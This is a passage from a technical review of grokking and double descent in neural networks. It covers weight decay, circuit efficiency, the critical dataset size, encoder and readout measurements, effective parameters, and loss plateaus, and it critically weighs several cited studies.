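The model also leaves out wrong labels. Epoch-wise double descent in image classifiers usually requires them, but the tables used to study grokking contain no errors. Work by Pezeshki and colleagues may connect the two cases, because in it the part of the answer that depends on features not yet learned acts like noise. In modular arithmetic, that part is nearly the whole table. Power and colleagues similarly remark that the data are effectively random to a network that has memorized a table without finding its rule.

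### Weight decay seems to have opposite effects

The most obvious difference between grokking and double descent is the role of weight decay. In double descent, it limits what a network can fit. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), test error can fall, rise and fall again as weight decay weakens, just as it can when network size or training time increases. In experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, moderate weight decay prevented the second descent.

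In grokking, weight decay makes generalization happen sooner. *Omnigrok* (2022) derives a grokking time inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. Grokking can happen without weight decay, but *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that it is then slower and often much harder to produce. If grokking and double descent both consist of a slow pattern overtaking a fast one, it is odd that weight decay helps the slow pattern in grokking but blocks it in double descent.

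In reply, Davies and colleagues speculate that weight decay may hinder memorization and so speed up the development of the solution that generalizes better. Later work supports this. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) ties the length of the delay to how much larger the weights of the memorizing solution are than those of the generalizing one. This gap was wider for modular multiplication than for addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. Networks trained to find which few bits of a string determine its label showed no delay. Under the theory, a delay can occur only if memorization is possible and takes much larger weights.

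The reply preserves the theory but weakens its claim to unify grokking and double descent, because the well-generalizing pattern comes late for different reasons in the two cases. In the linear model of Pezeshki and colleagues, weight decay penalizes the slow pattern most because the slow features need large weights, whereas in modular arithmetic it penalizes the fast pattern most because memorization needs them.

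Weight decay is also unlikely to explain why the networks trained by Davies and colleagues favored the slow pattern. They report a weight decay of 0.00001, compared with 1 in most of the experiments by Power and colleagues. At their step size of 0.001, weight decay this weak would by itself shrink the weights by only about 0.4% over 400,000 steps. Yet the networks grokked, so some other feature of training probably favored the slow pattern.

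### Changing the speed of different layers

The theory's best support comes from experiments that change learning speeds directly. Heckel and Yilmaz removed epoch-wise double descent from a five-layer image classifier by slowing learning in its final layer. Davies and colleagues see a parallel in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), where Liu, Kitouni and colleagues adjusted the learning speeds of two parts of a small network that learns to add the numbers from 0 to 9.

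The first part of this network assigns each number an embedding, a position that training can adjust. The second part, the decoder, receives the sum of two embeddings and produces the answer. The network can generalize if training spaces the embeddings evenly, because the embeddings of 5 and 9 then add up to the same value as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned the answer to 6 + 8 therefore gives the same answer for 5 + 9.

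Liu and colleagues trained the network on 45 of the 55 possible sums and tested it on the other 10, varying the step sizes for the embeddings and the decoder separately from 0.00001 to 0.01. They counted a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both passed 90% within 100,000 steps, with test accuracy passing at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. With a fast decoder and slow embeddings, the network memorized the training sums and did not generalize. With very fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, it eventually generalized, but slowly, because the decoder learned so inefficiently. The network generalized promptly when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

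Grokking closely resembles double descent in these experiments. In both, the end of the network learns too quickly for the layers that build its representation of the input, and rebalancing their speeds removes both effects. Each has a best ratio of speeds, beyond which further slowing does harm. Neither experiment changes the size of the network, so the order in which its parts learn clearly matters.

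Still, the parallel fits other theories as well as the pattern theory. Slowing the decoder makes memorization harder, which should help under any theory in which memorization competes with generalization. Liu and colleagues found that other restraints on the decoder work too. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, weight decay applied only to the decoder sped up generalization considerably. So did dropout, which switches off random units during training. With enough dropout, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared. Weight decay on the decoder did not help in the smaller network, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to its much smaller embeddings. Chou and colleagues have since based a joint account of grokking and double descent on the same division between a network's representation and its final readout.

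The pattern model doesn't explain why embeddings learn slowly. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) suggests one reason, which is that a symbol's embedding gets a learning signal only from examples that contain the symbol, while the rest of the network learns from every example. The paper proposes a separate step size for the embeddings, chosen to balance their updates against those of the next layer, and examines the effect of the ratio on four tasks. It reports faster and more stable learning, especially when some symbols are much rarer than others. It cautions that the frequency of updates can't fully explain why grokking comes after the network has fitted its training set, or why grokking depends on weight decay and the starting weights.

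## The theory that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete

The three-pattern model assumes that training eventually favors the pattern that generalizes well, but it doesn't explain why. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that this happens because, with enough training data, a general rule can produce the training answers with smaller weights than memorization needs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended this explanation to networks of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. Unusually, they try to cover all three phenomena in one framework.

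### The cost of memorizing

In this account, a circuit is any mechanism inside the network that turns an input into logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger logits still lower the loss by making the network more confident in the correct answers. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles on a balance between lowering the loss and keeping the weights small. A circuit therefore ends up stronger if it produces larger logits from the same weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

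As the training set grows, a memorizing circuit needs more weight norm because it has to store almost every new example. A circuit that implements the rule for modular addition needs no more, because it already gives the right answer to any new example. Suppose the rule takes 30 units of weight norm and memorization takes one unit per hundred examples. The critical dataset size is then 3,000, above which the rule needs less weight norm than memorization. Above that size, the network groks if the generalizing circuit also develops more slowly than the memorizing one. The network memorizes first, and weight decay then shifts weight to the rule.

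Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible problems. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers. In these networks, the weight norm needed to produce logits of a given size rose with the amount of training data. It did not rise in networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule, though the norm varied considerably between seeds in both kinds of network.

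They also predicted from this account that a network that had already grokked would lose its test accuracy if trained further on a small enough part of the data. This happened, and they named it ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped sharply at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay, as expected if that size depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposed that a network trained near the critical dataset size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy, which it called semi-grokking. This was hard to produce, though at least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it at the end of training. The paper also acknowledges that its account doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, and speculates that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay.

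### Four zones

Huang and colleagues used the same addition task and a similar one-layer transformer, but varied its width, the length of the vectors it uses internally. They trained networks of widths 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 examples, with 11 seeds per combination. Networks of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while those of width 32 needed 4,000. Huang and colleagues concluded from these results, rather than from circuit efficiency, that the critical dataset size falls as networks get larger.

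They then measured how much a network can memorize by assigning random answers to all 12,769 problems and checking how many it learned. This capacity rose with width while the critical dataset size fell, so the two curves cross and divide a chart of model size against dataset size into four zones.

| Zone | Amount of training data | What happens during training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorize | It memorizes part of the data, then generalizes to some extent, and training accuracy rises too | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
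| Ungrokking | Within its capacity, but below the critical size | It memorizes everything and doesn't generalize | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Within its capacity and near the critical size | It memorizes everything and later generalizes in part | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Within its capacity and above the critical size | It memorizes everything and later generalizes almost perfectly | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

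"Ungrokking" has a different meaning here. Varma and colleagues used it for a network that generalizes and then stops doing so, whereas a network in this zone never generalizes. The progression is also less regular than the table suggests. When Huang and colleagues trained five networks of width 8 that differed only in their seed, not all of them generalized, and those that did began at different times.

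The evidence for the zones comes from accuracy. Huang and colleagues inferred the critical size from final validation accuracy and did not measure how much weight norm each circuit needed at each width. In the abstract of the later conference version, they write of the "interplay" of memorization and generalization and don't mention circuits.

Averaging over seeds also makes the semi-grokking zone hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that it spans about 1,000 training examples at every width, which is surprising because Varma and colleagues rarely saw clear semi-grokking. A middling average can come from networks that each generalize partly, or from a mix of networks that grok and networks that don't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found such splits between seeds in other tasks and showed that they can make the average dip as models grow.

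### How double descent appears as networks get wider

The framework's main result explains when model-wise double descent occurs. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 15 widths from 4 to 100, again with 11 seeds each, and recorded their validation accuracy at the end of training. They plotted accuracy rather than error, so double descent appears as a rise, a fall and another rise.

With 2,600 training examples, the narrowest networks are in the progression zone. They can't memorize the whole training set, so they can only lower the training loss further by learning some of the rule. Accuracy on unseen examples first rises with width, then falls as the networks become able to memorize nearly everything, and is zero between widths 24 and 40. Networks of those widths can memorize all 2,600 answers, which is more efficient than learning the rule. In still wider networks, the critical dataset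 size falls toward 2,600 and accuracy rises again, though even at width 100 the networks only semi-grok.

With 3,000 examples, the critical size is reached at a smaller width. Accuracy dips between widths 28 and 36 but doesn't drop to zero, and the widest networks grok. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy doesn't dip. By the time a network is wide enough to memorize that many answers, the rule is already the more efficient solution, so the networks pass directly from progression to grokking.

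This specifies the width of the critical interval around the interpolation threshold, which the effective-complexity hypothesis doesn't. In the framework, the harmful range of network sizes starts at about the size at which a network can just memorize its training set, and ends at the size for which the critical dataset size has fallen to the number of training examples. If there is enough data, the end point comes before the starting point and there is no harmful range.

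Huang and colleagues also used the framework to predict that a rule that is harder to learn should produce a deeper dip for the same amount of data, because the critical dataset size should be higher at every width. They tested this by replacing a + b with (a + b)² modulo 113, again using 3,000 examples. The dip deepened, and accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened with ordinary addition.

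The test is less clean than they suggest. Because the order of a and b makes no difference in either task, they assumed the new task is no easier to memorize. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so each answer contains about 15% less information. Easier memorization would also deepen the dip, so both changes may have contributed.

The framework doesn't explain epoch-wise double descent. It describes where networks of different sizes end up, and none of its four zones includes a fall in test performance followed by a recovery. A network in the progression or grokking zone improves late, but the framework doesn't require its test performance to fall first.

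### Rising and falling weight norms

Progression and grokking can look alike in a plot of validation accuracy because in both, a network memorizes first and generalizes later. But Huang and colleagues found that the weight norm changes in opposite directions. It rose sharply as networks of width 8 began to generalize, and fell in networks of width 64 trained on the same number of examples.

The difference arises because the networks generalize for different reasons. A small network still has a high training loss after memorizing what it can, and learning the rule lowers that loss even if it takes larger weights. A large network has already fitted all the training data, so the rule's only remaining benefit is that it needs smaller weights. The framework therefore places two mechanisms on one chart without reducing them to a single cause.

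Later work supports the claim that the weight norm falls during ordinary grokking. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simple networks without attention on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. Kataria tracked the weight norm between memorization and generalization in a subset of runs. In all 14 of the tracked runs with a substantial delay between the two, the norm fell, to a median of 42% of its earlier value.

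Kataria also found that nearly all runs generalized when weight decay was at least 1, but fewer than 60% did when it was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable end state below a critical strength of weight decay. That would conflict with Varma and colleagues' finding that weight decay doesn't affect the critical dataset size. However, the runs stopped after at most 150,000 steps. According to Kataria's fitted formula, cutting weight decay tenfold makes generalization take more than four times as long, so many of the failed runs may have needed more time.

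Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, present evidence against the role of weight norm. They trained one transformer until it grokked addition modulo 113, then used it as a teacher for another network learning addition modulo 107. The second network learned from the teacher's output probabilities as well as from the correct answers. Networks trained on only 20% of the addition table did not generalize without a teacher, however strong the weight decay. With a teacher, they generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while their weight norm was rising.

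The experiment shows that a network can generalize without weight decay or shrinking weights, and Singh and colleagues take this as refuting the idea that these drive grokking. But the teacher's probabilities contain information that the bare answers don't, so the student has an easier problem than the one for which Varma and colleagues defined the critical dataset size. The experiment therefore doesn't show what drives grokking when there is no teacher.

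### Is the competition about cost or speed?

Circuit efficiency explains which solution a network should end up with after long training. Whether it memorizes first depends on how fast it learns each solution, and later experiments on this point don't fit the four zones well.

Song and Ye found transformers that generalized without delay, despite having more than enough capacity to memorize their training sets. This doesn't fit the framework, in which a network with that capacity memorizes before it generalizes. The relative speed of memorizing and generalizing fits the result better. Larger networks learned the division table faster, but the time they needed to memorize the same amount of random data fell even more steeply with size. In tests on ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal predicted the onset of grokking better than memorization capacity alone, although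 grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

The results for larger primes are also hard to reconcile with the framework, which places every sufficiently large network with ample data in the grokking zone. Song and Ye trained on half of the table, so larger primes meant more data. Formulas they had fitted to primes up to 139 implied that no network size would consistently show a delay for primes above about 168. They found a few exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. With enough data, networks of every size they tried sometimes learned the rule before memorizing the answers.

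A minimum dataset size can also arise from how quickly models generalize and memorize, rather than from weight norm. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes generative models that learn a rule from examples but start to memorize those examples later in training. Harder rules took longer to learn, while memorization began after about the same number of steps whatever the rule. More data delayed memorization. With 1,024 or 2,048 examples, the models memorized before they could learn one of the harder rules, but they learned it with about 4,000 or more. Larger models learned rules faster but also memorized faster, so increasing their size didn't necessarily help.

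Some evidence for the progression zone comes from language models. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that GPT-style models memorize their training data until they have stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. With more data than they can store, they memorize less and generalize more. The paper calls this the start of "grokking", but in the framework it corresponds to progression, because the models can't memorize all their data.

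### Making modular addition an emergent ability

Huang and colleagues also applied the framework to emergent abilities. They reasoned that language models have to memorize many facts while learning general skills, and that memorizing the facts might hold back the skills in smaller models. To imitate this, they combined 3,000 ordinary addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. A network could learn the addition rule but could only memorize the subtraction answers. It could tell the two tasks apart by the plus and minus signs.

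The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. Accuracy on new addition problems stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than a network that learns addition when trained only on that task. Accuracy then rose steeply, as is typical of an emergent ability.

Huang and colleagues plotted the best of three runs at each size, so the curve shows the size at which a network can succeed, not the size at which it usually does. The larger networks also had more layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

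They argue that the network has to keep its memorizing circuits because the random answers have no rule behind them, and that it can devote spare parameters to the addition rule only when its capacity far exceeds the training data. This is hard to accept as it stands, because doubling the number of random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 should have used up much more capacity but made little difference to the size at which generalization appeared.

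The networks also seem to have had more than enough capacity to store the training answers long before they generalized. A network 1,570 times the size of the experiment's smallest would have roughly 80 million weights. Song and Ye estimated that their small transformers could store about 0.8 bits per weight, which would give this network a capacity of around 60 million bits. The largest training set contained 9,000 answers, or about 61,000 bits. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, a lack of capacity can't explain the threshold.

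In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues split the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into one section used only for addition and another used only for the random subtraction answers. Networks then learned the addition rule at considerably smaller sizes, which Huang and colleagues regard as support for their explanation. But the split gives each task fewer units, so the improvement suggests that the main difficulty was interference from sharing units rather than having too few.

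Other work with mixed data gives different results depending on the tasks. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers on single-digit arithmetic and a list of capital cities. When trained on arithmetic alone, the smallest network solved the held-out problems and the larger ones did not. When the capitals were added, no network solved the held-out arithmetic problems, including one with 10.65 million parameters. This agrees with the idea that memorizing facts can keep a network from learning a rule, but the test is weak because they held out only four problems, all combining 5 and 7.

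*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a mathematical setting in which some labels follow a simple rule and the rest are random. With enough excess capacity, a single model can both learn the rule and store the random labels. The strength of regularization, a penalty on complex solutions similar to weight decay, affects how the model divides its capacity between the two. Memorization therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning a rule, and the very large threshold that Huang and colleagues found may be specific to their task and training method.

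All of their experiments use modular arithmetic, but *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports similar thresholds in language models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on a mix of ordinary web text and 320,000 invented biographies. Small models recalled almost none of the biographical facts. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the data. The jump in factual recall appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. Models also learned abruptly to calculate the slope between two points.

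Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as if it had a fixed budget of capacity to spend where it lowers the overall loss most. If r is the share of biographies in the data, the threshold is the model size at which

(1 − r) × (gain from more capacity for web text) = r × (gain from more capacity for biographies).

Each gain is how much one more unit of capacity reduces the loss on that kind of text. For web text, the gain shrinks as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful regularities. For biographies, it stays about the same, since each new fact reduces the loss as much as the last. Small models therefore use all their capacity for web text. Once the two gains are equal, additional capacity goes to the biographies, and recall rises quickly.

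Longer training didn't remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of them after training on each about 3,000 times.

The biography experiment is the closest realistic parallel to the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but the roles are partly reversed. Learning from ordinary text delayed memorization, whereas in their networks memorization delayed the learning of a rule. Competition between tasks can therefore produce a sudden improvement as models get larger, even when the ability that appears late is memorization.

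## Tests that separate grokking from double descent

Grokking and epoch-wise double descent could be the same phenomenon in three senses. Their curves could have the same shape, the same process inside the network could produce both, or both could respond in the same way to changes in training. Being the same in one sense doesn't guarantee being the same in another. In the pattern model, for example, changing two ceilings turns one curve into the other without changing the mechanism. Unrelated mechanisms can also produce similar curves.

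### Comparing the curves

Three differences are usually given for separating grokking from double descent. Grokking happens far past the interpolation threshold, and it doesn't need wrong labels. Its test performance also stays near chance until late in training, so there is little early learning to lose.

A similar discussion took place in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* by Nanda and Lieberum (2022). A reader, apparently rpglover64, asked why the post didn't mention double descent. The reply, apparently Nanda's, gave two reasons to doubt a connection. The most interesting kind of double descent involves changes in model size or the amount of data, and both are fixed during a grokking run. Epoch-wise double descent is closer, but its test loss falls before it rises, while the test loss in grokking starts at the level of uniform guessing and rises from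 there. The writer still guessed that a similar competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits might underlie both.

Two reasons for separating grokking from double descent are weaker now. Davies and colleagues have shown grokking with increasing model size, and they found that test performance improves slightly at first, when the network learns that zero divided by any nonzero number is zero. But a network that applied that rule perfectly and guessed evenly on everything else would have a test loss only about 1% below that of pure guessing. By contrast, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 typically classifies most test images correctly before its error starts to rise.

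In *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026) report both effects in a single training run. A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit whose adjustable settings are trained like the weights of an ordinary network. This one had two qubits and 45 settings, and learned to tell which of two concentric circles a point belonged to. Its error on 100 training points fell below 10% at epoch 184. Test error first fell to a local minimum of about 30%. It then stayed on a plateau until epoch 3,418, fell below 10% at epoch 5,477 and later reached zero. All the training points were labelled correctly, so a double-descent curve doesn't require wrong labels.

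Under the definition used here, however, this run is not grokking, because a test error of 30% on a two-class task is well below the 50% expected by chance. Pranjić and colleagues count a run as grokking if it takes more than ten times as long to reach 10% test error as to reach 10% training error. They also placed all the test points close to the best possible boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the network's boundary can change many answers. A substantial share of runs generalized promptly when the test points were 0.15 units from the best boundary, but none did when the distance was 0.05 or less. Moving the test points does not affect training, so the choice of test points can determine whether a run counts as grokking.

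In long runs without a penalty on large weights, test error often rose again after the second descent. Neither "grokking" nor "double descent" describes this later rise.

### Separating the encoder from the readout

Chou and colleagues compared the two phenomena inside the network. They split each network into an encoder, which consists of everything before the last layer, and a readout, which is the last layer. The encoder turns an input x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called its representation. The readout multiplies this list by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer:

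scores = W φ(x).

Test performance can be poor because the representation is poor or because the readout uses a good representation badly. Chou and colleagues used several measures to tell these cases apart.

The critical dimension measures how robustly the representation separates the possible answers. Inputs with the same correct answer form a cloud of points in the space of representations. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate these clouds in at least half of random projections, so a lower value means more robust separation. Two wide, flat clouds lying side by side may be easy to separate with one well-chosen boundary but still have a high critical dimension, because they overlap in most random projections.

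A linear probe is a new readout trained on top of the frozen encoder. Chou and colleagues trained theirs on the same examples as the network, with strong weight decay to discourage memorization. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the representation contains useful information that the network's own readout does not use.

Kernel alignment measures how closely the similarity of inputs' representations matches whether the inputs have the same answer, across all pairs of inputs. It is high if inputs with the same answer have similar representations. Under simplifying assumptions, including a frozen encoder and a squared-error loss, it also indicates how quickly a new readout would start to learn. Chou and colleagues calculated alignment separately for training and test inputs. They interpret a higher value on the training inputs as a sign that the readout is learning in a direction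 that favors those inputs.

### Representations during grokking

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and predicting a label determined by three of 40 bits. They trained a simple network without attention and a transformer on each task, using three seeds for each network and task. Only one of the transformer's three seeds on the bit task showed clear grokking.

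One test examines the proposal by Kumar and colleagues (2023) that grokking is a switch from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In the lazy stage, the network's features hardly change and most of the learning happens in the readout. In the rich stage, the features reorganize. A strict reading of this proposal implies that the critical dimension should stay nearly constant until test accuracy begins to rise, and then drop.

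It fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, roughly 20–80% of the total drop on training inputs and 5–50% of the drop on test inputs came before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues dated the start of the rise to when test accuracy reached 5% of its final value on the addition and permutation tasks, so little of the earlier drop can have occurred during the rise itself.

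This rules out a strict switch, but the percentages vary widely. Where only 5% of the improvement on test inputs came early, it is still fair to say that nearly all the useful change came late. The percentages also include the period when the network was still fitting its training set, so they don't show how much it improved during the delay alone. A later section on modular addition covers progress measures, which are other quantities that change while accuracy is flat.

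The process also differed between types of network, with the centers of the clouds coming to point in more distinct directions in the transformers and in more similar directions in the simple networks. Grokking on a single task can therefore involve different changes inside the network, and whether two cases share a mechanism depends on how detailed the comparison is.

Before test accuracy rose, kernel alignment was higher on training inputs than on test inputs, and the gap closed as grokking finished. The gap was much smaller in runs without grokking, but several of these runs used more training data, which could reduce the gap by itself. The comparison is cleaner for the modular-addition transformer, where both runs used the same amount of data and differed only in the initial scale of the outputs and the resulting step size.

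Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout settles on the training examples before the encoder is ready. Their alignment measure doesn't fully support this, because it is computed from the representations and labels, without the readout's weights. The gap between training and test alignment directly shows that the encoder organizes training inputs better than test inputs. This could push the readout toward memorization, but it also means that part of the memorization is in the encoder.

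### Representations during double descent

To study epoch-wise double descent, Chou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. The representation got worse partway through training. As test accuracy declined, the critical dimension rose, kernel alignment fell and the probe's accuracy leveled off. Measured against the correct labels, the probe was more accurate than the network, so a better readout could have avoided much of the decline. This fits Stephenson and Lee's finding that replacing the final layer removes double descent.

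When test accuracy recovered, the representations of the training images became more closely aligned with their assigned labels, including the wrong ones, than with the correct labels. Without wrong labels, neither the double descent nor these warning signs appeared.

Chou and colleagues say that the representation deteriorates and wrong labels then dominate the readout. That may describe the network accurately, but it doesn't explain the second descent. If wrong labels increasingly guide the readout, test accuracy should get worse, yet it improves. The network may store the mislabeled images separately from the rest, as the activations measured by Kubo and colleagues suggest. Closer alignment with the wrong labels would then be a sign that the network has limited their effect on other images.

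The measurements show that grokking and epoch-wise double descent differ more than the title *Two Speeds of Learning* suggests. In the arithmetic tasks, the representation improves throughout training, whereas in the image classifier it gets worse before test accuracy recovers. Dividing both networks into an encoder and a readout doesn't by itself show a common mechanism, because almost any classifier can be divided that way.

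### An example of grokking that resembles double descent

Chou and colleagues also examined an example of grokking from *Omnigrok*, in which a network learns to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The setup is unusual in that it uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and, in Chou and colleagues' version, starts with weights six times their normal size. Their network eventually reached about 80% test accuracy. They contrast this with the roughly 98% that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach on MNIST, though that figure is typical of training on the full collection.

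Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the representation worse. The readout also overfitted the training images more than the probe did. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and these problems disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore regard the example as an artifact of its training setup.

Needing an unusual training recipe does not by itself make the MNIST grokking spurious, since changing the training settings also eliminated grokking from the arithmetic tasks. The early deterioration on MNIST is stronger evidence of a difference, because it did not occur in those tasks. In this respect, the MNIST example resembles double descent more than it resembles grokking on modular addition. "Grokking" may therefore already cover more than one process, even without including double descent.

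### Effective parameters and two timescales

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a quantity that behaves similarly in grokking and double descent. They approximated the effect of each training step on the network's predictions by a linear formula and added up all the steps. With a squared-error loss, the prediction for any input is then a weighted sum of the n training labels, plus a term c that depends on the network's starting predictions:

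prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ + c.

The number of effective parameters is n times the average of s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² over a set of inputs. If every prediction is an equal average of all the labels, each weight is 1/n and the number is 1. If every prediction copies a single label, the number is n. A network with more effective parameters therefore relies more heavily on individual labels.

Jeffares and colleagues trained networks of increasing width to distinguish cats from dogs. As width increased, the number of effective parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images past the interpolation threshold. The largest networks fitted individual training labels closely while making smoother predictions on new images.

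In two examples of grokking, the effective parameters measured on training and test data also moved apart over training time, as test error kept improving after the network had fitted its training data. In one example, based on the MNIST experiment, generalization had been attributed to shrinking weights. In the other, a network learned a polynomial and generalized while its weights grew. Effective parameters are therefore a more general indicator of this late improvement than weight size, and they can be calculated without the test labels.

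Jeffares and colleagues suggest that grokking may be a transition into benign overfitting. This describes a common outcome, but networks can reach it in different ways. They also studied double descent over model size rather than training time. Neither of their grokking examples used modular arithmetic, and one was adapted from the experiment that Chou and colleagues consider an artifact.

Borkar (2025), in *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, proposes a common mechanism instead. SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, changes the weights using small random batches of data. Borkar starts from a mathematical result that a smooth enough function of very many variables depends mainly on a few of them. The loss can then be written approximately as

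loss = f(x, εy),

where x stands for the weights that matter a lot, y for the weights that matter little, and ε is a small number. With a step size of a, the weights in x learn at their normal speed, but those in y have an effective step size of only εa.

Early in training, x moves quickly toward its best value for the current y, which produces the first descent. The two then move at comparable rates, and Borkar argues that random jitter in x can stall or reverse progress, giving a flat stretch or a rise. Late in training, y slowly approaches its own best value and x follows, which produces the second descent. Borkar acknowledges that the account of the middle stage is an argument rather than a theorem, and the paper includes no experiments.

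The model also has only one loss, the expected loss over all data, and no fixed training set that the network could memorize. It therefore can't separate fitting the training data from generalizing, which is the distinction that matters most here. Borkar uses "grokking" for a flat stretch of loss between two descents, which is closer to a loss plateau than to grokking as defined here. Borkar's model and the regression studied by Heckel and Yilmaz both involve fast and slow learning, but the rise has a different cause in the regression. There it comes from label noise and occurs even when the training steps have no randomness.

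### Changing the training

The weight norm strongly affects when grokking happens. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks without attention on modular addition. The norm rose during memorization and then fell under weight decay. For addition modulo 59, the networks generalized when the norm reached about 55, whether they had trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table.

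This looks like a threshold, so the researchers tested whether the networks needed to reach it. Once the networks had memorized the training data, the researchers rescaled the weights at every step to hold their norm at a chosen level.

| Weight norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 |
| 100% | 4,077 |
| 115% | 13,426 |
| 130% | 27,925 |

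The networks could generalize at all these levels, so the usual value isn't a threshold. The norm controls the delay. Between 85% and 125% of the usual norm, each increase of ten percentage points roughly doubled the time to generalization. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. The networks used all their training data at every step, so the random batches in Borkar's explanation can't have caused the delay.

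The effect was about twice as steep in a small attention model, but adding layer normalization weakened it considerably. This common component rescales activations inside the network, so changing the size of the weights has less effect on the outputs. On the task of finding the relevant bits in a string, holding the norm high only reproduced the delay that weaker weight decay already causes.

Truong and colleagues contrast this slow relaxation of the weights with double descent, which they describe as a saddle-node bifurcation in a linear model. In this kind of bifurcation, a stable and an unstable resting point merge and vanish as some setting reaches a critical value. Just past that value, a system can linger near where the points merged before escaping. In the standard case, this delay is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the distance from the critical value.

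In their review of earlier work, they go further and place grokking and double descent in different universality classes, a term from physics for groups of systems whose behavior near a transition follows the same exponents. In their discussion, however, they decline to assert that the classes differ because they tested only a limited range of sizes, and they claim only a difference in mechanism.

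Even the narrower contrast has little support on the double-descent side. Truong and colleagues neither derive the saddle-node claim nor cite a source for it, and they trained no networks that showed double descent. The claim also doesn't fit the regression studied by Heckel and Yilmaz, in which each weight moves steadily toward a single resting point, so there is no second one for it to merge with. The first dip and the peak of the test-error curve do merge and disappear as label noise decreases, but they are features of the curve rather than states in which training gets stuck.

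Better evidence comes from the earlier experiments that changed how the models were trained. Weight decay usually has opposite effects on the two phenomena, but slowing the last layers can remove both the delay in grokking and the rise in test error in double descent. That similarity is the best evidence for a shared cause, but it is complicated by the encoder measurements, which show that before test accuracy improves late in training, the representation gets better in modular addition and worse in the image classifier. Chou and colleagues varied only the share of wrong labels in the double-descent experiment, so we don't know whether slowing the last layers would also keep the representation from getting worse.

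## Loss plateaus and sudden drops when the data are always fresh

Grokking and epoch-wise double descent both occur when a network trains repeatedly on the same examples. With fresh data there is no fixed set of examples to memorize, but training can still stall for a long time and then improve abruptly, so memorization isn't necessary for a sudden improvement.

### A plateau from two weights

The smallest model with a plateau multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. Suppose the correct output is s times the input, so that the product ab should equal s. With a loss of ½(s − ab)² and very small steps (an idealization called gradient flow), the weights change at the rates

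da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If both weights start at the same value u, they stay equal, and their product w = u² follows

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation. The time needed to get from a starting value w₀ to w is

t = (1/2s) ln [w(s − w₀) / (w₀(s − w))].

For s = 1, this gives the following times:

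| Starting value of w | Time to 10% of target | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
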